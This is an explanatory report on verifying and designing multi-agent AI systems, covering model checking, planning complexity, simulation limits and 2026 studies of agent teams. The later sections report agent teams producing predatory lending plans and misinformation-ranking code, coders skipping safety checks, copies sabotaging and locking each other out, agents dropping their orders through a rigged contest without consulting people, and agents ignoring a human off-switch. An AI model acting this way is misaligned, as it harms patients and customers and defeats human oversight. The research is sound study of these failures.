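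To check the formula, a program starts with the set of all states in which at most five agents are at bay A. It removes any state from which agents 1 to 5 can't guarantee that the next state is also in the set. It repeats this until it finds no more states to remove, and the formula is true in the states that remain.

A true formula doesn't mean the agents will use the strategy, because any of agents 1 to 5 might still prefer a shorter wait at bay A.

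### State explosion

The time needed to check an ATL formula grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each delivery agent can be in one of four states: on the road, queuing, at bay A or at bay B. Ten agents then have 4^10, or 1,048,576, joint states, and twenty have about 1.1 trillion. If each of the ten agents also has two options in every state, the checker has to consider more than a billion joint moves.

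If the agents are identical and the rule depends only on how many are in each state, the checker can record those counts instead of tracking each agent separately. Ten agents then have only 286 combinations, and twenty have 1,771. Checkers can also store large sets of states in compressed form instead of listing every state.

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) tested a compression-based checker on a group of simple robots. Thirty robots had about 10^27 joint states, yet the check took 18 seconds. With 60 robots it took over 14 minutes, and with 90 the checker did not finish building the model within an hour.

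### Verification for any number of agents

Checking that 60 robots behave correctly doesn't prove that 61 will. For some systems, Kouvaros and Lomuscio solve this problem by finding a cutoff, a group size for which any property that holds also holds for every larger group.

In their example, each robot moves along its own track and tries to stop between positions 2 and 4. Its sensor can be wrong by one position, and the robot stops when the reading is 3 or more. They wanted to prove that whenever a robot has stopped, it knows that every other robot is between positions 2 and 4. A robot "knows" this if it is true in every situation consistent with the robot's own state.

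This property compares two robots at a time, and the cutoff is two, so verifying a system of two robots proves the property for any number. The checker verified that system, which has 201 states, in under 0.1 seconds. It also showed that a stopped robot doesn't know whether the others have stopped, because their sensors may have given different readings.

The cutoff is so small because the robots hardly affect each other. The method requires identical agents, each of which either acts alone or joins an action that all of them take together. Agents also can't respond differently to different actions by their environment, which seems to rule out a slot keeper that admits some agents and turns others away. The property can't refer to the "next step" either, because that would make it possible to count the agents and so make the problem undecidable.

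Later work relaxed some of these conditions:

- Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, found cutoffs for three classes of system in which agents have different roles.
- Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, allowed a limited proportion of agents to be faulty, and calculated how large a proportion one method for gathering a swarm can tolerate.
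- Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems that agents can join and leave while they run.
- Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extended the approach to agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

The general problem of verifying systems of any size is still undecidable. Most cutoff methods need special tuning for each class of system, as *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) points out. A designer who wants a guarantee for any number of agents therefore has to choose, early on, a form of interaction that a known method covers. Such a guarantee is much easier to get for the protocol that language-model agents follow than for the models themselves.

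### Finding the best plan

Checking a design is often easier than finding a good one, especially when agents see different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) measured how much harder planning becomes when a second agent has its own observations.

In the model, the agents share a goal. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and chooses an action, and the combined actions determine what happens next and how much reward the team gets. The planner must decide in advance what each agent should do after any sequence of observations. The number of steps is fixed and smaller than the number of states.

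For one agent that can see only part of the situation, the problem was already known to be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every instance of the two-agent problem in polynomial time.

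The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of hours they cover. Say an agent sees either a short or a long queue each hour and then picks one of two bays. Over three hours, a plan must set an action for each of 14 possible histories, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, possible plans. Over four hours, there are 30 histories and about a billion plans. Two such agents have about a billion billion pairs of plans.

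A single agent also has many possible plans, but it can summarise what it has seen as a set of probabilities and use them to work out the best action. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on observations the first can't see.

Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle. Two agents are each told the location of one square on a huge board and must name a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together on neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other got, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if they agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. The board can be exponentially larger than its description, and finding out whether a valid tiling exists can take an enormous amount of time.

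Letting the agents communicate doesn't necessarily help. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that communication left the worst case unchanged in every class of problem they considered. They also found that some teams with a definite goal, whose members don't affect each other's movements or observations, can compute the best plan in polynomial time. Planning for an unlimited number of steps, however, is undecidable even for one agent, as Garrido-Merchán notes.

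Partial observation also limits the reply to Edmonds and Bryson. Alur and colleagues report that ATL checking is undecidable in general when cooperating agents each see only part of the state, even in a finite model. But that result applies to deciding whether a suitable strategy exists. If the designer has already given every agent a fixed rule that uses limited memory, a program can still check those rules in a finite model.

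These are also worst cases, and a designer usually needs a good plan rather than the best one. It therefore makes sense to get a candidate design from experience, simulation or a language model, and then check it.

### What simulation can miss

Simulation can handle systems too large or messy to check exhaustively, but designers can easily read too much into clean results. Suppose a designer simulates 30 mornings in the yard and the agents never get stuck. If they actually got stuck on 10% of mornings, there would still be a 4% chance of 30 clean runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the designer can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

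As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of clean runs gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with those runs, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at that confidence takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out one in a thousand takes 2,995. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the simulated yard behaves like the real one.

Timing faults are especially easy to miss. Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 orders, and three agents can do so in about 5.6 trillion. A fault like the one behind the AWS outage might occur in very few of these orders. A model checker covers all of them, so it is much better suited to finding such faults.

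Marks (2012), in *Analysis and synthesis*, explains the difference in terms of logic. A simulation can show that certain conditions are enough to produce a behaviour, and it can disprove a general claim by finding a counterexample. It can't prove a general claim unless there are few enough possibilities to try them all. Model checking is close to a simulation that covers every possibility.

More runs don't help if the simulated agents differ from the ones that will use the real system. A designer might simulate ten copies of one language model for convenience, when the real yard will serve agents from several firms. If every copy picks the left bay in a tie, the simulation will predict severe crowding that a mixed group might avoid. A simulation can also miss crowding. Ten copies might split evenly between the bays because they all number themselves in the same way, but crowd one bay in the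 real yard, where other agents use a different convention.

People also adapt to a system after it opens. If the slot keeper favours agents that promise to arrive early, their owners may start promising times they can't meet. A simulation with fixed habits would miss this. An ATL check considers every move the other agents could make within the model, so it would cover false promises if the designer had included them, but neither method covers a move that nobody thought of.

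In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm suggests that designers should decide what kind of prediction they need. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather and the general character of each season, but they are much worse at predicting the weather at times in between. Similarly, a designer may be able to predict which patterns will emerge in a group without knowing exactly when or where. For instance, if queue reports are delayed, a designer can predict that all ten delivery agents will swing back and forth between the bays, but not which bay they will crowd first.

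Fromm agrees with Edmonds and Bryson that there is no formal recipe for designing emergent behaviour. A designer can easily run a set of local rules and see what pattern they produce, but working backwards from a pattern to the rules is hard. Simulation alone won't solve this, because there are too many possible rules to try blindly. Fromm recommends moving repeatedly between a theory of the whole group and experiments on its parts. This is sensible advice, but it depends heavily on the designer's skill. Fromm jokingly compares the method to shutting a graduate student in a room with a computer and waiting for a solution.

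### Verified protocols for language-model teams

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches for teams of language models. A language model turns a plain-English task into a protocol that sets out the agents, the locks they share, the messages they may send and the steps each should take. A model checker then explores every order of events, within a limit on how many messages can queue up. If the agents can get stuck, the checker returns the sequence of steps that leads there, and the language model uses it to repair the protocol.

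If an agent may either approve a draft or ask for changes, the checker explores both possibilities, however unlikely one of them is, so nobody has to predict what the agent will decide. In a task where seven agents work on a large survey paper, the checker found that a central agent could finish while another was still revising its work, which would leave other agents stuck. After two repairs, the checker searched 7.7 million states and found no violations.

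Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks. Thirty of the protocols passed the first time, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. Every check took less than a minute.

They then ran teams with verified and unverified protocols under the same conditions. Verification cut the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%, which is still high for protocols that the checker had proved free of deadlock. The checker didn't test for livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress, so livelock may explain some of the remaining stuck runs.

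The agents also didn't always follow the protocol. They received their steps as instructions in a prompt, and the software around them blocked only messages and locks that weren't in the protocol, so they could still take permitted steps in the wrong order. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of runs with verified protocols and this software deadlocked, and Xia and colleagues traced those deadlocks to steps taken out of order. They suggest that the software track each agent's place in the protocol.

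The proof also doesn't cover how good the work is, whether every agent gets a turn, or whether the team ever finishes. Designers have to test for these separately.

Software can enforce the order of steps, at least for a single agent. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system in which a developer writes rules about what must happen before what. The software restricts the model's output during generation so that the agent can't take an action that breaks a rule. Agent-C achieved 100% compliance on its benchmarks. In the yard, such a rule might stop an agent from entering bay A before it has received a slot.

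This kind of guarantee is useful only if the rules are right. Checking that agents followed the conference rule, for example, would not have revealed that it let a co-author review their own paper. A language model can draft rules from a plain-English policy, but someone still has to check that they match what the policy's author intended.

Other systems provide less than a full proof. The software in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks messages between negotiating agents against specific rules as they are sent, which is fast enough for a live system. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes runtime monitoring as the most technically mature approach. It warns against relying on a language model for these checks, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify that plan when asked to review it.

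The survey also describes AgentGuard, which combines observation with proof. It learns a statistical model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. A model checker then uses the statistical model to calculate the probability of particular outcomes. The calculation is exact, but the statistical model can be wrong if the agent starts behaving differently.

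## Does good conduct carry over from one agent to a team?

Developers mostly train and test a language model's ethics as a single agent dealing with one user. Unless good conduct carries over to teams, a team needs its own tests and its own design. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured whether it does by giving the same jobs to one agent and to a team of copies of it. The teams often behaved worse, but the gap varied so much between models and tasks that testing one agent is little help in predicting what a team will do.

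### Twelve tasks with a conflict built in

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 12 tasks in which the unethical choice helps the business.

Ten of the tasks involved writing a consulting proposal. Each scenario drew on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against companies, such as a lender that charged minority borrowers more. The agents in the team had roles like research director or web search intern and emailed each other. One of them wrote the proposal. The single agent got the same list of roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing.

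Language models then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so it measures whether a model follows its developer's standard, not whether it is ethical in a wider sense.

In the other two tasks, a project manager split the job of writing a program between coding agents, who approved each other's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both programs by running them on new data.

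With Claude Opus 4.1, teams averaged higher scores than single agents on business goals and lower scores on ethics in both settings. Single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams' proposals. Some of this gap came from refusals, which single agents made more often and which usually earned top marks for ethics. Without any refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

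In one scenario, a bank wants to make more from its loans and has noticed that its most profitable customers are often poor or from minority groups. A single agent refused to target vulnerable people and suggested fairer loans, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting zip codes where households earn under $45,000 with loans designed to be refinanced, and advised the bank to keep records to defend itself against regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

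The higher business scores don't necessarily mean that the teams were better consultants, because proposals lose points on the business rubric for switching to a more ethical problem. The ethics gap doesn't depend on that rubric, and human raters found it too when Shen and colleagues had them judge 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters had to consider what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers, and only one rated each proposal, so it isn't clear how closely two raters would have agreed.

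### How ethical concerns get lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that dividing up the work narrowed what each agent thought about. Agents with broad consulting roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only had to search the web or forecast revenue tended not to. A concern usually disappeared if the manager didn't write it into a subtask.

The concerns that agents did raise often had no effect. Other agents ignored the emails about them and then stopped writing to the senders. A refusal ends the job when there is only one agent, but here it only left the team with one fewer contributor.

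Peer approval didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method still approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work.

In another run, the team's documentation said the program should minimise misinformation, but its code ranked the articles most likely to be false first. As a result, 88% of its recommendations were false, compared with 20% for a single agent. Different agents had written the documentation and the code. This looks more like an ordinary mix-up than a willingness to spread false news for profit. If so, better ethical training wouldn't have prevented it, but running the finished program and checking the results probably would have.

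Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, and found that its structure had only small effects on ethics.

### The gap in other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
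|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on two kinds of task. It stayed the same on the news task because both became more careful by the same amount.

The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams, but this is only weak evidence that good conduct carries over. Single agents running on GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics, so a team couldn't score much lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI also didn't train its models on Anthropic's constitution. Grading them with a rubric based on OpenAI's own published guidelines revealed differences in only some scenarios.

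### A sepsis classifier built by nine agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers and others, looked for the causes of the gap and ways to close it. The study tested five Claude models, most of them newer. The researchers also released magelab, the software that ran their teams of agents. It reads each agent's model, role, tools and contacts from a single file, so other researchers can change one feature of a team and run it again.

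Their main experiment used a version of the sepsis task. One manager divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a set of files but couldn't message each other. They had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if all of them have sepsis. The budget allows treatment for only 14 patients, so staying within it means missing at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

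The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases that the program catches or, for the news task, the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points teams scored below single agents.

| Model | Gap on sepsis | Gap on news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
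| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a team that does well on one task may do very badly on another.

The Mythos Preview teams caught fewer sepsis cases than the budget allowed. The best remedy raised their average score by 84 points, and no score can exceed 100%, so without it they caught at most 16% of cases on average. A good classifier could have caught up to half within the budget. The teams had built a bad program, often without anyone checking it, so putting money ahead of patients probably doesn't fully explain the missed cases.

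### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility resembles the volunteer's dilemma. To measure it, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it.

Mythos Preview teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they found harm, even though a team of nine has nine chances to do each of these things. In experiments with people, by contrast, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. But each coder had received one module to write, so keeping to it was partly obedience. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to the assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that goes beyond it can also cause harm.

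They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups goes away after allowing for particular behaviours. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis. The gap shrank as the researchers allowed for each behaviour in turn:

1. Allowing for whether any agent tested the program, the gap was 18.4 points.
2. Allowing also for whether any agent discovered harm, it was 16.8 points.
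3. Allowing also for whether any agent attempted a fix, it was 3.9 points.

The three behaviours together therefore account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84% of the gap.

This doesn't prove that they caused 84% of it. The researchers controlled whether a run used a team, but not whether its agents tested anything, and agents that test their work may be more careful in other ways.

On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance. At least one agent discovered harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs on that task, compared with 27% on sepsis. Differences in how the programs were designed may explain more of the news gap. In the earlier study, single agents usually built fixed safeguards into their news programs, such as filters for sensational headlines, and teams almost never did.

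### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to bring teams up to the level of a single agent. Some added a group chat or reviews by partners, fellow coders or the manager. Others made every coder, the manager or one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program. The coder who became safety lead could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work.

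The table compares some of these with an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis, in points | Gain on news, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy. On sepsis it did better than a single agent with ordinary instructions, and about as well as one also reminded that it was responsible for safety. On news it closed only about two-thirds of the gap. The safety lead made a large difference on sepsis but almost none on news, so a designer shouldn't rely on a lead alone.

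The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Testing, discovering and fixing harm account for 76% of the lead's benefit on sepsis but only 6% of the specification's. The specification appears instead to make the coders more cautious in their own modules.

Reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either. This fits the idea that when everyone is responsible for a job, it can go undone.

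Opus 4.1 produced similar results on ten consulting tasks. An ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Opus 4.7 teams also had some gaps, and the other models' gaps were smaller. Missing data weaken some of these comparisons. In one condition, the researchers had to exclude 124 of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6, including runs that never produced a proposal.

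All of this evidence on remedies comes from Claude models. A lead agent also helps only if it follows its instructions. For software like the sepsis classifier, it would be worth testing an automatic check that runs the finished program on real data and blocks release if the program misses too many patients.

### Biases that no single agent shows

Teams can also acquire preferences that their members don't start with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two random agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and didn't know it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on one shared letter, usually within 15 rounds.

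Some letters won much more often than others, though all would have been equally likely to win if the agents had no preference. In their first game, copies of Llama 3.1 choosing between the letters Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to even to be chance. By the third game, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent with no history can't reveal this bias.

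Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results can't distinguish new conventions from something the models picked up in training. This is a reasonable concern about the claim that conventions emerged spontaneously, because the naming game is well known. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. However, knowing the game wouldn't obviously explain why different models favoured different letters. Either way, the agents' first choices didn't predict what the group would do.

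### A few extreme members

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. The number needed depended on the model and the letter. In one case, one agent in a group of 48 was enough, while another case required two-thirds of the group. In a warehouse where the agents had all agreed to keep left, a single faulty newcomer might be harmless or might change what everyone does.

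*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated societies of 104 agents running on newer models. A few agents were instructed to hold extreme views and never change them. In an election scenario with five extremists, average opinions moved towards the extreme by about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-5.5, by 2.9 with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and by 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These averages include the extremists' own answers, but those can account for at most 0.3 points of the movement.

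In a financial crisis scenario, average opinions moved by 2.80 points with one extremist, 2.83 with five and 2.83 with ten. The researchers measured these shifts against a survey taken before the discussion, not against a discussion without extremists. Talking about a financial crisis might have alarmed the agents anyway, so the similar figures may not mean that one extremist has nearly as much influence as ten.

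A repeated prisoner's dilemma provides better evidence, because the researchers also ran it without extremists. Adding agents that always defected cut the cooperation rate from 95% to 83% with GPT-5.5, and from 78% to 65% with GLM-4.7. If the game used five extremists, as the other experiments did by default, their own defections would explain less than half of each fall. The rest would have to come from ordinary agents cooperating less.

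### Agents that would each wait for a person

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee, correct or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when an agent has an incentive to be corrigible. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. If the agent isn't sure the action is good and the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as the other two options, because the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it would do harm.

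If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting has a cost. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the agent prefers to wait as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is less certain and when it trusts the person's judgement more.

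They then ask what happens with several agents. They call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are switched off. A group is collectively corrigible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to wait, and if no agent in any equilibrium would rather act or switch off than wait. (They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.)

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Each agent thinks its own campaign will probably make a small profit and the other's a small loss. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. An agent on its own would wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. The table shows what each agent expects when both are active.

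| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both ignore the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited. Neither waits because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

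Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents are also collectively corrigible, however many there are, if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Without that condition, in some cases every agent is individually corrigible but "everyone waits" is not the only equilibrium. A small bonus for acting together can be enough to cause this. For example, an agent might expect 0.4 from its action and wait whenever it expects no more than 0.5. If both agents acting adds 0.15, the agent expects to contribute 0.55 when the other acts, so it no longer waits.

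The model makes several assumptions:

- There is one person in charge, who knows the true value of every option but sometimes chooses badly.
- The agents all receive the same payoff, though they may disagree about what it will be.
- Each agent knows what the others believe.
- They choose at the same time and can't communicate.

The problem depends on the manager making mistakes. It would disappear if the manager always picked the best option, since waiting only gives the manager more to choose from. Letting the agents talk might also help them agree to wait.

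The theorem shows that collective failure is possible, not that it is common. Agrawal and colleagues report finding such failures with many ways of combining payoffs, but the agents in their main example were barely corrigible to begin with. Nobody has shown that teams of language-model agents reason like this about human approval. Still, the result shows that testing each agent with the others switched off can't establish that the group will accept oversight.

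### Whether one agent is the right standard

Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their target because it sees the whole problem and has had alignment training. That makes it a useful comparison but not always a good standard. On the sepsis task, single agents running on Mythos Preview caught at most three quarters of the cases on average, against a goal of 95%, so a team that matched them would still have been unsafe.

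A program can also get a high safety score by treating every patient. It never misses a case, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. In the earlier study, single agents on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated everyone by default, while teams found more selective methods that saved money but missed a few more patients. Whether the teams did worse depends on how many unnecessary treatments a hospital would accept to catch one more case.

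The goals in these experiments were also unusually harsh. On the news task, neither target could be met, even on its own. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were true, so any full list of 50 had to contain at least 10% misinformation, twice the limit. The 50 most popular articles had a total of about 4.3 million views, and the target was 5 million. Goals like these help reveal what agents will sacrifice, but they can't show how often a team would misbehave on a job it could do properly.

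A designer therefore needs to measure a team against the requirements of the job as well as against a single agent. A hospital could first decide how many missed cases it would tolerate, then hold any program to that limit, whether one agent or nine wrote it.

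## Do more capable agents remove the need for group design?

The ethics gap between a single agent and a team didn't shrink steadily as Claude models improved. But ethics is only one part of working in a group. A more capable delivery agent might foresee the queue at bay A, notice that a report is out of date, or realize that no other agent will report the jammed door.

After its experiments of August 2026, Anthropic concluded that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". On this view, coordination is a separate property that someone has to design into the group or train into the agents. Some of Anthropic's own results, however, support the opposing view that coordination is a skill like any other, so better models will learn it and designers can stop worrying about roles, rules and payments.

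Better models could also reduce the need for group design by doing the whole job alone. Kim and colleagues advised against adding agents when a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, and many single agents now do. However, *PACE* (2026) points out that the high and low scores behind that threshold come from different benchmarks. A group can still outperform a strong single agent. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic reports that the best single agent scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while a multi-agent system scored 86.6%.

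### Problems that newer models handle better

In one of Anthropic's tests, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because the scouts' reports overlapped and a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

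As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models did better in every scenario. One would expect capability to help here, because a single agent can solve the problem by reasoning carefully about what it has read. An unscripted liar might be harder to catch, because it could adapt once the listener became suspicious.

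Mythos 5 was also much better at pooling scattered facts. In the test that split the facts among four agents, the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time, and no other model's groups passed 36%. If four agents voted at random between the two options, the right one would win a majority 31% of the time, counting ties as failures, so most of the models did about as well as chance or worse.

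Anthropic concludes that performance on this task rises with intelligence. But according to *Consilience* (2026), an earlier benchmark of 15 models, run by Li, Naito and Shirado in 2025, found that neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted how well a group pooled its facts. Both findings could be right if the skill appears only at a level those models hadn't reached. Even so, one model's very high score is weak evidence of a steady trend.

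The most dramatic change was in how agents handled conflicting orders. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted the endings into four types:

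- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the agents are still fighting when time runs out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, ended in force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked out the other agents before making peace. The strongest models were better at ending the conflict but not reliably better at avoiding force, and they could use it more quickly. In a real system, a lockout could cause damage before the agents reached a truce.

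Agents can also agree to a truce without consulting the people who gave the orders. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language produced the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In other runs, agents asked a person to intervene, which seems better when the orders conflict. A lock outside the agents' control would have stopped even the older models from fighting over the program, although someone would still have had to choose a language.

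In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement across 11 models from seven companies. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a path through a grid. Either one agent saw the whole puzzle, or two copies of the model each saw part of it and exchanged messages. The "collaboration tax" is the difference between the scores in these two setups. One agent could usually solve the puzzles, so the tax mostly reflects the difficulty of working together.

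The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs. The strongest lost less, but still lost some. Sun and colleagues say that the loss always fell as capability rose. The pattern may be less regular, because their chart orders the models by average loss rather than by an independent measure of ability.

Most of the reported failures were in how the agents communicated. Agents stated things that neither had seen, didn't ask for missing facts, didn't combine their two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding an instruction about each of these to the prompt recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 points), so some of what looks like a lack of ability can be fixed with simple changes to the prompt.

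Stronger models also seem to lose less performance as small teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 performed fairly steadily in teams of two, three and four, while weaker open models declined more sharply.

### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Anthropic tried much larger groups on a job where agents depend on each other's work. Between 10 and 80 copies of a model had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests, which became part of the game only if someone merged them.

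In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on shared files, and they shared files a lot only compared with the other models.

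Sonnet 5 was the newest model in the test but not the most capable. Its agents worked together better than those of Mythos Preview, which was at least as capable, so ability alone doesn't explain the difference. It may come from how Anthropic trained the two models.

It isn't clear that sharing files is better, though. Keeping to separate files is good practice if the parts fit together. The experiment can't settle this because all the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn.

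Anthropic also compared three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, art direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference.

This is evidence against relying on job titles to organise a group. It is weaker evidence against specifying cooperation in general, because these prompts only described an organisation. A fuller specification would also have defined which agents could change which files and which tasks had to be finished first, and software could have enforced those rules.

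### Copies that make the same choice

Eighteen of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which was mostly a nuisance. Anthropic saw the same tendency when agents had far more freedom. It asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half chose to build either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

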